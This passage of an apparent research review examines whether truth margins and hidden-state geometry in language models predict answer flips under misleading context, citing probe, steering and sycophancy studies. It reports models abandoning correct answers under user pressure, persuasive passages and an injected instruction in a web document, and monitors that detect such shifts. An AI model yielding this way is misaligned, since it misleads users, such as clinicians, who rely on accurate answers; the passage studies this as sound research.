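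A more basic problem is that neither measure depends on which answer is true. For a true statement, *v* points from the refuting completion to the supporting one, and for a false statement it points the other way. Swapping every true and false label in the dataset would reverse both vectors but leave their angle and lengths unchanged. The measures therefore describe how differently a model represents the instructions to support and to refute a statement, whichever of the two is correct. Adarsh and colleagues have separate evidence that truth can be read from these states. Probes trained on the states were usually most accurate in the middle layers, and shifting the states along the difference between the true and false averages reversed nearly all answers in every model except Qwen.

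The design also excludes errors, because the prompt specifies the answer the model should write, and Adarsh and colleagues kept only statements for which it followed all four prompts. With context, Llama followed the instruction in only 41% of cases when the text agreed with what the model should have learned, and in 51% when the text contradicted it. The angle correlated only weakly with changes in the output probabilities of "True" and "False". Relative length reached correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 with these changes in the middle layers on some datasets but not on others.

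The contradicting texts are also an imperfect substitute for misleading context. They were written to conflict with GPT-4's answers, and the smaller models may never have learned the relevant facts. A text that contradicts what a model has learned may also be true.

Adarsh and colleagues suggest monitoring the angle in systems that retrieve documents, because an unusually large angle in the later layers might indicate a conflict between a document and what the model has learned. An operator could compute the angle without knowing the right answer. But a conflict also arises when a document corrects the model's mistake, so a large angle would at most be a reason to check the document.

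### Irrelevant text moves the representations too

Any text added to a prompt changes the hidden states that follow it. To measure how much of the change depends on the text's meaning, Adarsh and colleagues replaced each passage with random letters, random words, grammatical nonsense, an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph or a passage belonging to another statement. They then compared the last layer under relevant and irrelevant context.

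In Llama and Mistral, relevant context usually rotated the vector further than nonsense did. For the political claims, the difference was 12° to 14° in Llama and 18° to 21° in Mistral. But on one of the legal sets, random letters and random words rotated Llama's vector about 10° further than the real company descriptions did. In the two smaller models, relevant context mostly rotated the vector no further than nonsense did, except when it contradicted what a model should have learned. In SmolLM, the difference was instead in the vector's length, which was greater for relevant context in 39 of 40 comparisons, though often by only a few hundredths. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that smaller models have too few dimensions to give each context its own direction. But the four models come from four different developers, so size is only one of several possible explanations.

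Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, had already found a similar sensitivity with probes. They measured how much a probe's score for an answer changes when a related statement comes before it. One of their questions is whether the shortest period of daylight in New York falls in December or June. The preceding statements say that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there, which supports "December" and contradicts "June". The researchers then scrambled the letters of these statements, or replaced them with unrelated ones, and divided the change in the score by the change caused by the real statements. A ratio of 0 would mean that irrelevant text had no effect, and a ratio of 1 would mean that it changed the score as much as relevant text did.

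The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on school science questions, at the layer where each probe was most accurate. The ratios are averages that leave out extreme values.

| Probe | Average score, supported answers | Average score, contradicted answers | Ratio, scrambled text | Ratio, unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained without context | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
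| Difference of means, trained without context | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression, trained with context | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means, trained with context | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Without a preceding statement, the answers' scores averaged about 0.5, so relevant statements moved the scores in the right direction on average, even for probes trained without context. For individual answers, though, scrambled text often moved the score about as far as relevant text did. A ratio near 1 means that a single answer's score is noisy whenever the prompt contains text that the probe's training data lacked. It does not mean that nonsense consistently makes answers look true or false, because the ratios ignore the direction of the change. Training with context reduced the noise but did not remove it.

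Using an old probe to detect flips has a serious problem: a change in one answer's score may only reflect the longer prompt. A study can control for this by adding irrelevant text of the same length to the same question and counting only the change beyond what the irrelevant text causes.

Schouten and colleagues also tested what happens when the prompt labels a supporting statement incorrect. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version was more sensitive than the base version to whether the prompt affirmed or denied the statement. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier claims as true, even against its own assessment. If so, instruction tuning may make it easier for misleading context to distort a model's representations.

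### Why false sentences might lower confidence in true ones

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why models represent truth along a direction, which leads to a prediction about misleading context. The explanation starts from the idea that false statements tend to occur near other false statements. A model that recognises one claim in a text as false can therefore predict the rest of the text better.

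They support this idea with a collection of news articles in which annotators labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Only 2.1% of the events were false, but two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is fairly weak evidence, because an event may be labelled false when the article correctly reports that it did not happen.

To show that the idea is sufficient, Ravfogel and colleagues trained very small models on artificial sequences of two facts, each consisting of a subject and an attribute. Either both attributes were right or both were random. If a share ρ of the sequences is true and there are very many possible attributes, recognising which kind of sequence it is reduces the average loss on the second attribute by

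H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the models developed a direction that separated true from false sequences. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches. The direction appeared after about 7,500, at roughly the same time as the models began to assign a lower probability to the correct second attribute when the first was false.

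The mechanism compares the attribute in the text with the one the model has memorised. Their contributions to the hidden state largely cancel out if they match and leave a remainder if they don't. The next step scales every hidden state to the same length, so a large remainder shrinks the other components. Suppose a state has a component of 1 in favour of the memorised answer to the second question. After a true statement, the state has no other components, so scaling it to length 1 leaves this component unchanged. After a false statement, remainders of 2 and 2 in other directions give the state a length of 3, and scaling reduces the component to 1/3. The model still favours the memorised answer, but with less confidence.

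For larger models, this account predicts that after false sentences, the direction separating true from false pulls the model away from the right answer. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the prediction in Llama-3-8B, with sentences about which language someone speaks. After two false sentences, the right final word was about 4.6 times less probable than after two true ones. They then averaged the hidden states of true and of false sentences at layer 11 and added three times the difference to every hidden state in that layer:

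*h* → *h* + 3 · (mean(true) − mean(false))

Pushing the representations along this direction tended to raise the probability of the right answer, even after false sentences, so the direction can influence the output. This doesn't show that the false sentences lowered the probability through the same direction, because a strong enough push could also compensate for damage done elsewhere. A stronger test would remove only the movement that the false sentences cause along this direction and measure how much of the lost probability returns. The experiment also covered only one model and one kind of fact.

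Misleading context argues for a particular wrong answer, while the false sentences in the experiment only created a setting in which false claims were common. Misleading context also works by looking true, but Ravfogel and colleagues' mechanism requires a model to register a claim as false, which it might not do with an invented medical guideline. Their account therefore seems to explain a general loss of confidence better than a switch to the suggested wrong answer.

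### Truth and the answer that the prompt calls for

A probe's failure under misleading context is evidence about truth only if it is clear that the probe detected truth to begin with. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a simple prompt to show why this can't be assumed, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a logistic regression probe on Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They attached "Yes" and "No" to each question in turn and recorded the hidden state over that answer. The probe separated right from wrong answers cleanly.

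They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. On new questions, the probe now scored wrong answers higher than right ones. The model's own accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, which here means it was following the instruction. The same reversal occurred in Qwen3-14B.

The probe may never have read truth at all. In an ordinary prompt, the true answer is also the one that the prompt calls for, so a probe trained only on such prompts can learn either property:

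| Prompt | Answer | Is it true? | Does the prompt call for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Right | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary | Wrong | No | No |
| Opposite day | Right | Yes | No |
| Opposite day | Wrong | No | Yes |

The last two columns are identical in the two ordinary rows, so a probe trained only on ordinary prompts cannot separate the two properties. Training only on opposite-day prompts that the model obeys would not help, because the columns are then exact opposites and a probe could succeed by reversing its sign. The training data must include both kinds of prompt, because adding more examples of just one kind does not separate the properties.

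Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on both kinds of prompt, with the true answer as the label. They report that the new direction was robust to the opposite-day instruction. A linear probe cannot recover truth from the other two properties in the table alone, because an answer is true if an ordinary prompt calls for it or a reversed prompt doesn't. A linear probe that works in all four rows must therefore use another signal that tracks truth. Evidently, truth stays readable under an explicit instruction to answer wrongly, even though the output follows something else, and the first probe's reversal was misleading.

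### Conversations that reverse a probe

The mixed training did not protect the probe against other kinds of context. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma two existing conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. After each turn, they computed the sum of the question-level gaps along the truth direction:

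margin = Σ [score(right answer) − score(wrong answer)]

For general questions, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative, so the probe now rated the wrong answers as more factual. The model's own answers changed in much the same way:

| Questions | Accuracy without a conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
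|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

We would expect this pattern if the answers to particular questions crossed an unchanged boundary. If the whole truth direction had rotated, it should have disturbed the general questions too. Lampinen and colleagues partly selected for stability on the general questions, because they chose the layer where the probe worked best on them, including after the conversations. But general and topic questions differed in every layer where factuality was reliably readable, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the difference.

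Truth may still have been readable for the topic questions along some other direction. The second probe had learned to separate truth from one explicit instruction, and a long conversation changes which answer is appropriate in a different way than an instruction does. A new probe, trained on topic questions in many such conversations and tested on a conversation it hadn't seen, could help show whether such a direction exists.

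Several other results suggest that the representations change with the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument about consciousness between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story, clearly presented as fiction, had much less effect than a conversation. Adding a final turn to the chakras conversation, in which the model criticised its earlier replies, partly restored the margin. Whether Gemma had written its side of the conversation or received a finished script made little difference. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

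These conversations are few and extreme, and they last several turns, while the misleading context in a medical benchmark may be a single sentence. But they show that a probe can stay accurate on general control questions while failing on exactly the questions the context concerns, so a check on general questions would not have revealed the problem.

The same danger applies to steering. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction to the hidden states just before the answer, to predict whether the right answer was "Yes". Without a conversation, pushing the hidden states along this direction made the model say "Yes" more often to the chakras questions. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it say "No" more often. For consciousness, the effect was similar before and after.

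### A few attention heads that select the answer

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) started from the model's output and looked for the parts of the model that change its answer. They used general-knowledge questions with four options and placed a passage arguing for one wrong option before the list. The passages appealed to logic, credibility or emotion. Control prompts had a neutral sentence in place of the passage. They examined only targeted flips, in which the model switched from its answer on the control prompt to the option the passage favoured.

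For each attention head, they ran the persuasive prompt with that head's output replaced by its output from the neutral prompt. Most replacements had almost no effect. In each of the four model families tested, one or a few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the recovery. In Llama-3, restoring the output of the most important head, in layer 17, raised the probability of the right option by an average of 47 percentage points.

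The outputs of this head formed four clusters, one for each option, near the corners of a triangular pyramid. The hidden states just before the head showed little of this structure. The output stayed at the correct option's corner when persuasion failed, but jumped to the corner of the wrong option that the persuasion supported when it succeeded. Sun and colleagues conclude that persuasion causes a sharp switch rather than a gradual loss of confidence.

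The head copies information from whichever option receives most of its attention, rather than working out the answer, and the persuasive passage changes which option that is. When the researchers restored only the head's pattern of attention and left the copied content alone, they recovered 42 of the 47 points. They traced the shift in attention to a single direction in the hidden states over the option tokens. The option with the highest score along this direction tends to receive the most attention, and artificially raising an option's score made the models choose it more often. Heads in earlier layers set these scores, and they attend mainly to keywords in the persuasive passage and the punctuation next to them.

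Sun and colleagues then trained a small correction to the way these heads distribute attention. On new questions with persuasive text, it raised accuracy by 12 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model, and left over 95% of decisions on neutral prompts unchanged. In a second task, models had to choose the best of four web documents, one of which contained an inserted instruction to prefer it. The correction reduced how often they chose that document by 29 to 47 percentage points, but when there was no inserted instruction, it left only 68% to 82% of their decisions unchanged.

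The four corners represent which option the model chooses, regardless of whether it is right, so a jump between them doesn't show whether the model still represents the original answer as true. Linear probes on the hidden states that determine the head's attention could distinguish the right option from the wrong one that the passage supported, but they could have done this by detecting only which option the passage argued for. Comparing the right option with a wrong one that the passage did not mention would avoid this problem.

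Linzmayer and Elhadad found that a bare assertion such as "The correct answer is D" caused more flips than fabricated medical evidence. A mechanism that responds to keywords might explain this, because the assertion names the option directly and needs no interpretation. However, Sun and colleagues studied general-knowledge questions with passages that give reasons, and the models in the medical study reasoned at length before answering.

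Flips may still be predictable in advance despite the sharp jump, because the scores that control the head's attention vary continuously even though the final choice does not. If the right option leads by 3 on one question and by 0.5 on another, a passage that reduces the lead by 1 will flip only the second.

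## Does a small gap beforehand predict an error under misleading context?

A small truth margin in a model's output makes a flip more likely, at least when the misleading text comes with the question. It is unknown whether a small gap in the hidden states does the same. A literature search in October 2026 found no study, clinical or general, that measures the distance between a question's right and wrong answers in the hidden states, then adds misleading context and checks which answers flip. The search was not exhaustive, so such a study may exist.

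The closest evidence comes from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's opinion or other social pressure. Some of these studies measure the margin before applying pressure, but only from the model's output. The studies that use hidden states read them only after the model has received the user's suggestion.

### When the push exceeds the margin

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe a flip as the crossing of a threshold. They give a model a question with the right answer *a* and one wrong answer *b*, and compute the truth margin:

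*S*₀ = log P(*a*) − log P(*b*)

They then add a sentence that supports *b* and compute the same difference again, which gives *S*ₜ. The shift is Δ*S* = *S*ₜ − *S*₀. It is negative when the sentence moves the model towards the wrong answer, and its size is the push. A model that first preferred the right answer flips when

−Δ*S* > *S*₀

Suppose question A has a margin of 2.0 and question B has a margin of 0.5. The table shows each margin after two different pushes, along with the right answer's share of the two answers' combined probability.

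| | No misleading text | Push of 1.2 | Push of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 2.0 (88%) | 0.8 (69%) | −0.5 (38%) |
| Question B | 0.5 (62%) | −0.7 (33%) | −2.0 (12%) |

The weaker push flips only question B, the stronger one flips both, and a push of 0.3 would flip neither. A small margin therefore makes a flip more likely, but the outcome also depends on the push, which nobody can measure until the model has read the misleading text.

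The push also varies between questions. If it is normally distributed with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 1, question A flips 21% of the time and question B 76% of the time.

The threshold condition follows from the definitions, so experiments can't refute it, but they can test whether the push is unrelated to the margin. If the push were always the same multiple of the margin, the margin would not predict which questions flip. A multiple of 0.9 would flip none of them, and a multiple of 1.1 would flip them all.

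### Flip rates under different kinds of pressure

De Marez and colleagues tested 56 open-weight models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They took questions from PlausibleQA, a dataset with several plausible wrong answers to each question, and showed each model the right answer paired with one wrong answer at a time. They averaged the margin over both orders of the two options. They kept a pair only if the model preferred the right answer and had also produced it in at least one of 20 free-form attempts. The median was 19 correct attempts out of 20, so lucky guesses probably had little effect.

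Combining every remaining pair with 13 manipulations produced about 147,000 observations. Eight of the manipulations supported the wrong answer. The other five were controls that added a social detail, such as the user being a professor, without supporting any answer.

| Support for the wrong answer | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| An expert | 55% |
| A random person's testimonial | 46% |
| The user, from very unsure to very sure | 17%, 24%, 34%, 47% |
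| A reward for choosing it | 33% |
| The opinion of the majority | 21% |
| None (five controls) | Below 1% |

Every pair appears in every row, so the margins are the same throughout and the variation from 17% to 55% comes entirely from the push. Individual models' rankings were also similar to the overall ranking, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. An operator who can guess what kind of misleading text to expect therefore has information that no measurement of the question can provide.

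### Margins in different models

De Marez and colleagues also used margins to explain why some models flip less than others. The difference between two models after the same manipulation is the sum of two parts:

difference in *S*ₜ = difference in *S*₀ + difference in Δ*S*

They compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. On identical questions, the base models flipped 23.3% of the time and the instruction-tuned models 16.3%. The instruction-tuned models had larger margins, by a median of 10.75, but also larger shifts, by a median of 2.67.

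These raw figures exaggerate both differences, because the margins of instruction-tuned models are spread 3.9 times as widely. When De Marez and colleagues divided each model's values by the standard deviation of its margins, instruction-tuned models had margins 1.10 standard deviations larger, and the difference in the shift was close to zero. On this scale, instruction tuning seems to increase the margin for the right answer without reducing the shift that misleading context causes. A margin of 3 may thus be large for one model and small for another, just as raw distances between hidden states are not comparable across models.

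A larger average margin doesn't always prevent flips. With a reward for the wrong answer, instruction tuning raised the typical margin by as much as in the other conditions but lowered the flip rate by only 0.7 percentage points, because it prevented 327 flips and caused 301 new ones. The average margin doesn't show this because only questions near the threshold can easily cross it.

The study also divides the questions into four groups by margin. Instruction-tuned models flipped less than their base versions in every group, by 3.7 to 9.6 points. Among instruction-tuned models, larger ones flipped less in every group, while size made no clear difference among base models. These results compare models with each other, so they don't show how steeply the flip rate falls as the margin grows. The comparison of base and instruction-tuned models contains 28,704 paired observations but covers only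 87 different questions.

### Loosely and firmly held answers

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence that margins predict flips within a model. They tested 13 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from different stages of training in five model lineages. They drew questions from four multiple-choice sets, including 1,140 from MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects.

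For each question, they computed how far the model's own answer *â* led a randomly chosen wrong option *x*, both before and after adding a suggestion *s* that named *x*:

gap₀ = log P(*â*) − log P(*x*)

gap(*s*) = log P(*â* | *s*) − log P(*x* | *s*)

push = gap₀ − gap(*s*)

This gap comes from the output probabilities of the option letters, despite its name. When the model's own answer is right, gap₀ is the truth margin. A flip to *x* requires a push at least as large as gap₀. With more than two options, a push that large doesn't always cause a flip to *x*, because a suggestion in favour of B can also make a model switch from A to C.

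Yao and colleagues took the questions that each model answered correctly on its own and sorted them into fifths by gap₀. They then placed a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before each question. The instruction-tuned and other post-trained models flipped on 12% to 52% of these questions overall. Their flip rates fell steeply from the fifth with the smallest gap₀ to the fifth with the largest, where they were a few percent. The same ordering appeared on all four sets.

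The researchers also measured whether the push grows with the margin. Within a model, the push varied by at most a factor of two or three across the fifths, while the margin grew several-fold. A margin measured beforehand is useful because answers with large margins get roughly the same push as answers with small margins, so they usually survive it.

The misleading text in both studies is mostly bare assertions. Linzmayer and Elhadad's fabricated clinical evidence may work differently, because its effect probably depends on how plausible the claim is to the model. Both studies also take the model's answer immediately, with no reasoning beforehand.

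### After the model has answered

The margin is much less useful for predicting errors when the suggestion comes in a second message. Yao and colleagues let the models answer and then sent either the objection "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" or a version of it that named a wrong option. They compared the results with each question's margin from the original prompt.

After the bare objection, the released models changed more than half of the correct answers that had the smallest gaps beforehand. Among the fifth with the largest gaps, they still changed 6% to 52%, depending on the model. The three base models that Yao and colleagues could test changed far fewer answers, and almost none of those with the largest gaps.

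After the statement "I think the answer is B", the models trained beyond the base stage changed their answers on 61% to 100% of questions. Every version of OLMo-2 after the base stage changed all of the answers with the largest margins, and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 and Mistral changed nearly all of theirs. In Qwen2.5, the rate fell from almost 100% in the fifth of questions with the smallest margins to about 25% in the fifth with the largest. The margin was therefore almost useless for predicting changed answers in all of these models except Qwen2.5, where it remained informative.

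Yao and colleagues interpret the uniform flipping as compliance with the user rather than a response to evidence. If flipping depends on a threshold, the push in conversation must be large enough to overcome even the largest margins. The clinical follow-up messages that Manczak and colleagues studied also arrive after the first answer, so the success of margins with single prompts shouldn't be taken as evidence that they would predict errors there.

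### When nearly every answer changes

Some misleading text has a similar effect without a second message. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) sorted questions by how certain a model was of its own answer, then gave the model a single source to read. Four of the five models followed the source almost regardless of their certainty, in 96.7% to 100% of low-certainty cases and 94.0% to 98.7% of high-certainty cases.

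The threshold account allows for both this result and that of Yao and colleagues, although the two seem to contradict each other. If the push exceeds almost every margin, as the push of 2.5 does in the example above, the margin can't predict which answers change, because almost all of them do. The margin also has little predictive value if the push is so weak that almost no answer changes. It should be most useful when the typical push is near the middle of the range of margins.

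The false text in MisleadQA may be closer to the strong end, since it misled the models Wang and colleagues tested about three quarters of the time. The true but inapplicable text misled them much less often, so a margin could make more of a difference there.

### Many flips come from firm answers

Even when a small margin strongly predicts flips, many flips can occur on questions with large margins. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on questions near a model's decision boundary than on questions the model answered with certainty. But in the most affected models, questions answered with certainty still accounted for about half of the total effect.

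Flip rates can differ widely between two groups of questions even when a score that separates the groups misses many flips, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 25 of 100 questions are close to the boundary and flip 60% of the time, while the other 75 flip 20% of the time. Each group then produces 15 flips, so an operator who sends the 25 questions close to the boundary to a clinician catches 15 flips and misses 15. A score that only distinguishes the two groups has an AUROC of 0.68, despite the 40-point difference in flip rate.

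High stated confidence doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its answer either. De Marez and colleagues cite Anagnostidis and Bulian, who found that models resist wrong suggestions better on questions they usually answer correctly. But De Marez and colleagues also cite Sharma and others, who in one case saw GPT-4 switch its answer after stating 98.9% confidence.

Yao and colleagues point out that a large lead protects wrong answers from correction as well as right answers from bad suggestions. Their released models gave their own answers a median probability of 0.89 to 1.0, well above their accuracy. An operator without an answer key can compute how firmly a model holds its answer, but this doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

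### Changes that happen without pressure

Questions with small margins are also more likely to change for reasons unrelated to the misleading content. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) controls for this in conversations where the researchers had written the model's first verdict themselves. In one version, the user's next message contained an opposing opinion. In another, it was a neutral remark about having looked at the question again that evening. The measure of yielding is the difference between the two:

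yielding = ½ · Σ [flip rate after opposing opinion − flip rate after neutral remark]

The sum covers the two verdicts the researchers could plant. At the end of the first stage of OLMo-3 7B's pretraining, the model abandoned the planted verdict with an average probability of 0.46 after the neutral remark alone. If an opposing opinion raised this to 0.70, a simple count would give a flip rate of 70%, but the opinion would have caused only 24 percentage points of that.

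The control also matters for comparisons between questions. Suppose the model changes its answers to small-margin questions 40% of the time after a neutral remark and 60% after an opposing opinion, and its answers to large-margin questions 5% and 25% of the time. The margin predicts changes well, but the opinion adds 20 percentage points in both groups. Here the margin identifies unstable answers, but not answers that are especially vulnerable to misleading content.

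Merely naming an option also pushes models towards it. In Yao and colleagues' study, the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. The added sentence moved the models towards B even when its source was a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". A test of misleading context should therefore include a control sentence that mentions the wrong option without supporting it.

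### From the output to the hidden states

The truth margin is itself a measurement of a hidden state, though a very specific one. At the end of the network, the model multiplies the final hidden state *h* by a vector *u* for each possible next token. For two answers that are each a single token, such as A and B, the margin is

log P(A) − log P(B) = (*u*_A − *u*_B) · *h*

if *h* already includes the model's final rescaling. A gap along the direction *u*_A − *u*_B in the last layer therefore predicts flips exactly as well as the margin does, because the two are the same number.

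This direction separates the letter A from the letter B, not true from false. Swapping the two options changes the right answer's letter and so moves it to the opposite side, but a truth direction should still place it on the true side. A gap along the truth direction in a middle layer is therefore a different quantity from the output margin, and results for output margins may not apply to it.

The gap and the margin are likely to be related, since the model computes its output from the hidden states. But Liu and colleagues found that most disagreements between probes and outputs occur when at least one of them is uncertain. In a test of flips, those are the questions with small margins or small gaps, where prediction matters most. The gap could help predict flips on these questions if it contains information that hasn't reached the output, or it could be a noisier version of the margin.

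A gap measured after the misleading text can't replace one measured beforehand, because Adarsh and colleagues found that even context that contradicts what a model should have learned can widen the gap.

### Answers that survive rewording

The closest study based on hidden states varied the questions without changing the right answer, instead of adding misleading context. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, asked whether a correct answer is more reliable if the hidden states behind it change little when the question changes form. They collected 2,592 facts and 1,819 mathematical problems, and wrote 76,766 versions that varied in wording, format, context or language. They tested 16 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

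Their first measure, latent state stability, applies to individual questions. It is built up in several steps:

1. Take the hidden state at the last token before the answer, and convert the states of different layers to a common space.
2. Average the states over all versions of the same kind, such as all translations.
3. Remove the shift that this kind of change causes in other questions, since every translated question moves in a similar way.
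4. Measure how far the corrected average lies from the state for the original question, and divide by the typical distance between two different questions of the same type.

If *d* is the resulting distance, taken as the median over the kinds of change and averaged over the last quarter of the layers, then

stability = 1 / (1 + *d*)

A question that doesn't move scores 1. One that moves as far as the typical distance between two different questions scores 0.5.

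The other measure, knowledge topology stability, describes a whole group of questions, such as all those about people's native languages. Shi and colleagues computed the distance between every pair of questions in the group, ranked the distances, and checked whether the ranking stayed the same when the questions changed form. A value of 1 means the ranking didn't change. Every question in a group gets the same score, so this measure can't be used to identify a fragile question within the group.

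To test the measures, they selected the questions that a model first answered correctly. They left out one kind of change, computed stability from the others, and checked the model's accuracy on the kind they had left out. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Measure | Accuracy, high stability | Accuracy, low stability |
|---|---|---|
| Latent state stability (questions) | 83.8% | 66.3% |
| Knowledge topology stability (groups) | 90.1% | 65.8% |

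These differences are large, but difficulty may explain part of them. This concern is strongest for the group measure, because a model may have learned native languages better than some other kind of fact.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether stability improves predictions based on features of the model's output. The table gives the AUROC for predicting failures under the held-out kind of change.

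| Predictor | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Output features | 0.599 | 0.715 |
| Output features and question stability | 0.610 | 0.717 |
| Output features and group stability | 0.615 | 0.726 |
| Output features and both measures | 0.615 | 0.733 |

The hidden states added 1.6 points in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger one. Most of the gain came from the group measure. The question measure alone added only 0.2 points in the 7-billion-parameter model. This comparison is close to the test of added value that geometric scores need, and it shows a small gain.

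An operator could compute these measures without an answer key, but only by running several versions of every question. However, stability is different from correctness and from the gap between two answers. A model can evidently be consistent on questions it can't answer, since Gemma-3-1B solved just 2.2% of the mathematical problems but had an average question stability of 0.68 on them, while Qwen2.5-32B solved 75.6% with a stability of 0.57. And because none of the changed prompts argued for a wrong answer, the study measures how well answers withstand ordinary variation rather than pressure toward a particular answer.

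### Changing the probe instead of the prompt

*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* has a similar name but measures something different. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) changed the labels used to train the probe and left the prompts and hidden states of 16 open models unchanged. They used statements about cities, word definitions and medical indications, such as "Pentobarbital is indicated for the treatment of insomnia".

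They first trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, including Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's statements about invented things and statements from fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"). They then relabelled one of these groups as true, retrained the probe, and measured how far the truth direction had rotated and how many statements had changed sides of the boundary.

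Relabelling the statements about invented things reversed up to 40% of the probe's judgments, with the largest effect on word definitions. Relabelling the fictional statements, which the models had probably encountered in training, reversed at most 8.2%. Dies and colleagues conclude that stability depends more on how familiar the content is than on the form of the sentence. The invented names had almost the same distribution of letter pairs as the real ones, so spelling is an unlikely explanation.

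These reversals are changes in a probe's output. The models received no misleading text and gave no new answers, so the 40% doesn't measure how often misleading text changes an answer. The result matters here because a question-level gap is a distance along a truth direction, and that direction can depend heavily on how researchers label unfamiliar statements. A study of rare diseases or new drugs should check whether the ranking of its gaps holds when that labeling changes.

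### Reasoning can settle the outcome later

Models that reason before answering pose another problem for early prediction, because they may not have chosen an answer when the prompt ends. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt was a conversation in which the user shared personal context, then asked a school science question and suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts without the conversation.

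To find where a model commits itself, Duszenko cut the reasoning before and after each sentence and let the model finish it 20 times from each point:

importance = share correct without the sentence − share correct with it

If 16 of 20 completions are right before a sentence and 5 of 20 are right after it, the sentence's importance is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. Duszenko calls a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.50. In one example, a user whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami suggested the wrong answer to a question about tectonic plates. The log-probability margin was +5.4 before the model wrote a sentence mentioning the village and −2.4 afterward.

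Linear probes on the hidden state at the end of a sentence distinguished sycophantic anchors from sentences that committed the model to the right answer. Their balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 74% to 85%. A regression on the same kind of hidden state predicted the current margin between the right answer and the suggested one, with an R² of up to 0.74. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for.)

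Duszenko also trained probes on the last token of the prompt and on each of the 30 tokens before an anchor. Prediction from the prompt alone was weak in all four models, and prediction improved as the reasoning approached the anchor. Duszenko concludes that the prompt doesn't determine the outcome.

This result makes it less likely that a measurement taken before the misleading text can predict the error. The last token of Duszenko's prompts comes after the user's suggestion, so a hidden state there can reflect both the question and the pressure. A hidden state over the question alone contains less information and would have to predict the outcome from an earlier point in the prompt. However, Duszenko searched only the last quarter of the layers, while other studies usually read truth best near the middle, so these probes might have missed a signal. Filtering out questions that the models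 often got wrong also removed many of those with small margins.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the sycophantic anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning. So a monitor might be able to stop or restart a long answer fairly early, even if no measurement of the prompt could have predicted the problem.

### Detecting the change as it happens

Probes perform much better on hidden states from during or after the change. But the anchors also differ in wording, which a monitor could detect without access to the hidden states. In the Llama model, the word "user" was ten times as common in sycophantic anchors as in the sentences that led to right answers. Duszenko reports that the probes outperformed methods based on the text alone when the anchors were strong.

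*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a probe that detects whether a response is sycophantic. On close paraphrases of its training prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 1.00 and classified at least 99% of cases correctly. When the pressure instead came as an objection after the model had answered, the AUROC was about 0.8 and accuracy fell to about 50%. The probe still ranked sycophantic responses above others fairly well, but its cut-off was wrong for the new kind of pressure. An operator would need labelled examples of that pressure to set a new cut-off.

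Such a probe can help catch a wrong answer before it reaches the user, but its AUROC can't be compared with that of a prediction made before the misleading context appears.

### What a direct test would compare

MedMisBench and MisleadQA contain most of the material for the missing experiment. Researchers could measure the output margin and the hidden-state gap on the question alone, add the misleading text, and record the answer changes beyond those that a neutral sentence causes.

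The useful comparison is between questions with the same margin but different gaps. Suppose two groups both have a margin of 0.5, but the right and wrong answers lie 0.2 apart along the truth direction in one group and 1.4 apart in the other. If the same kind of misleading text flips 60% of the answers in the first group and 40% in the second, the gap adds information that the output lacks. If it flips half of the answers in both, the geometry may still correlate with flips across all questions, but an operator could get the same warning from the output probabilities without measuring the gap.

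## What has been found inside models on clinical questions?

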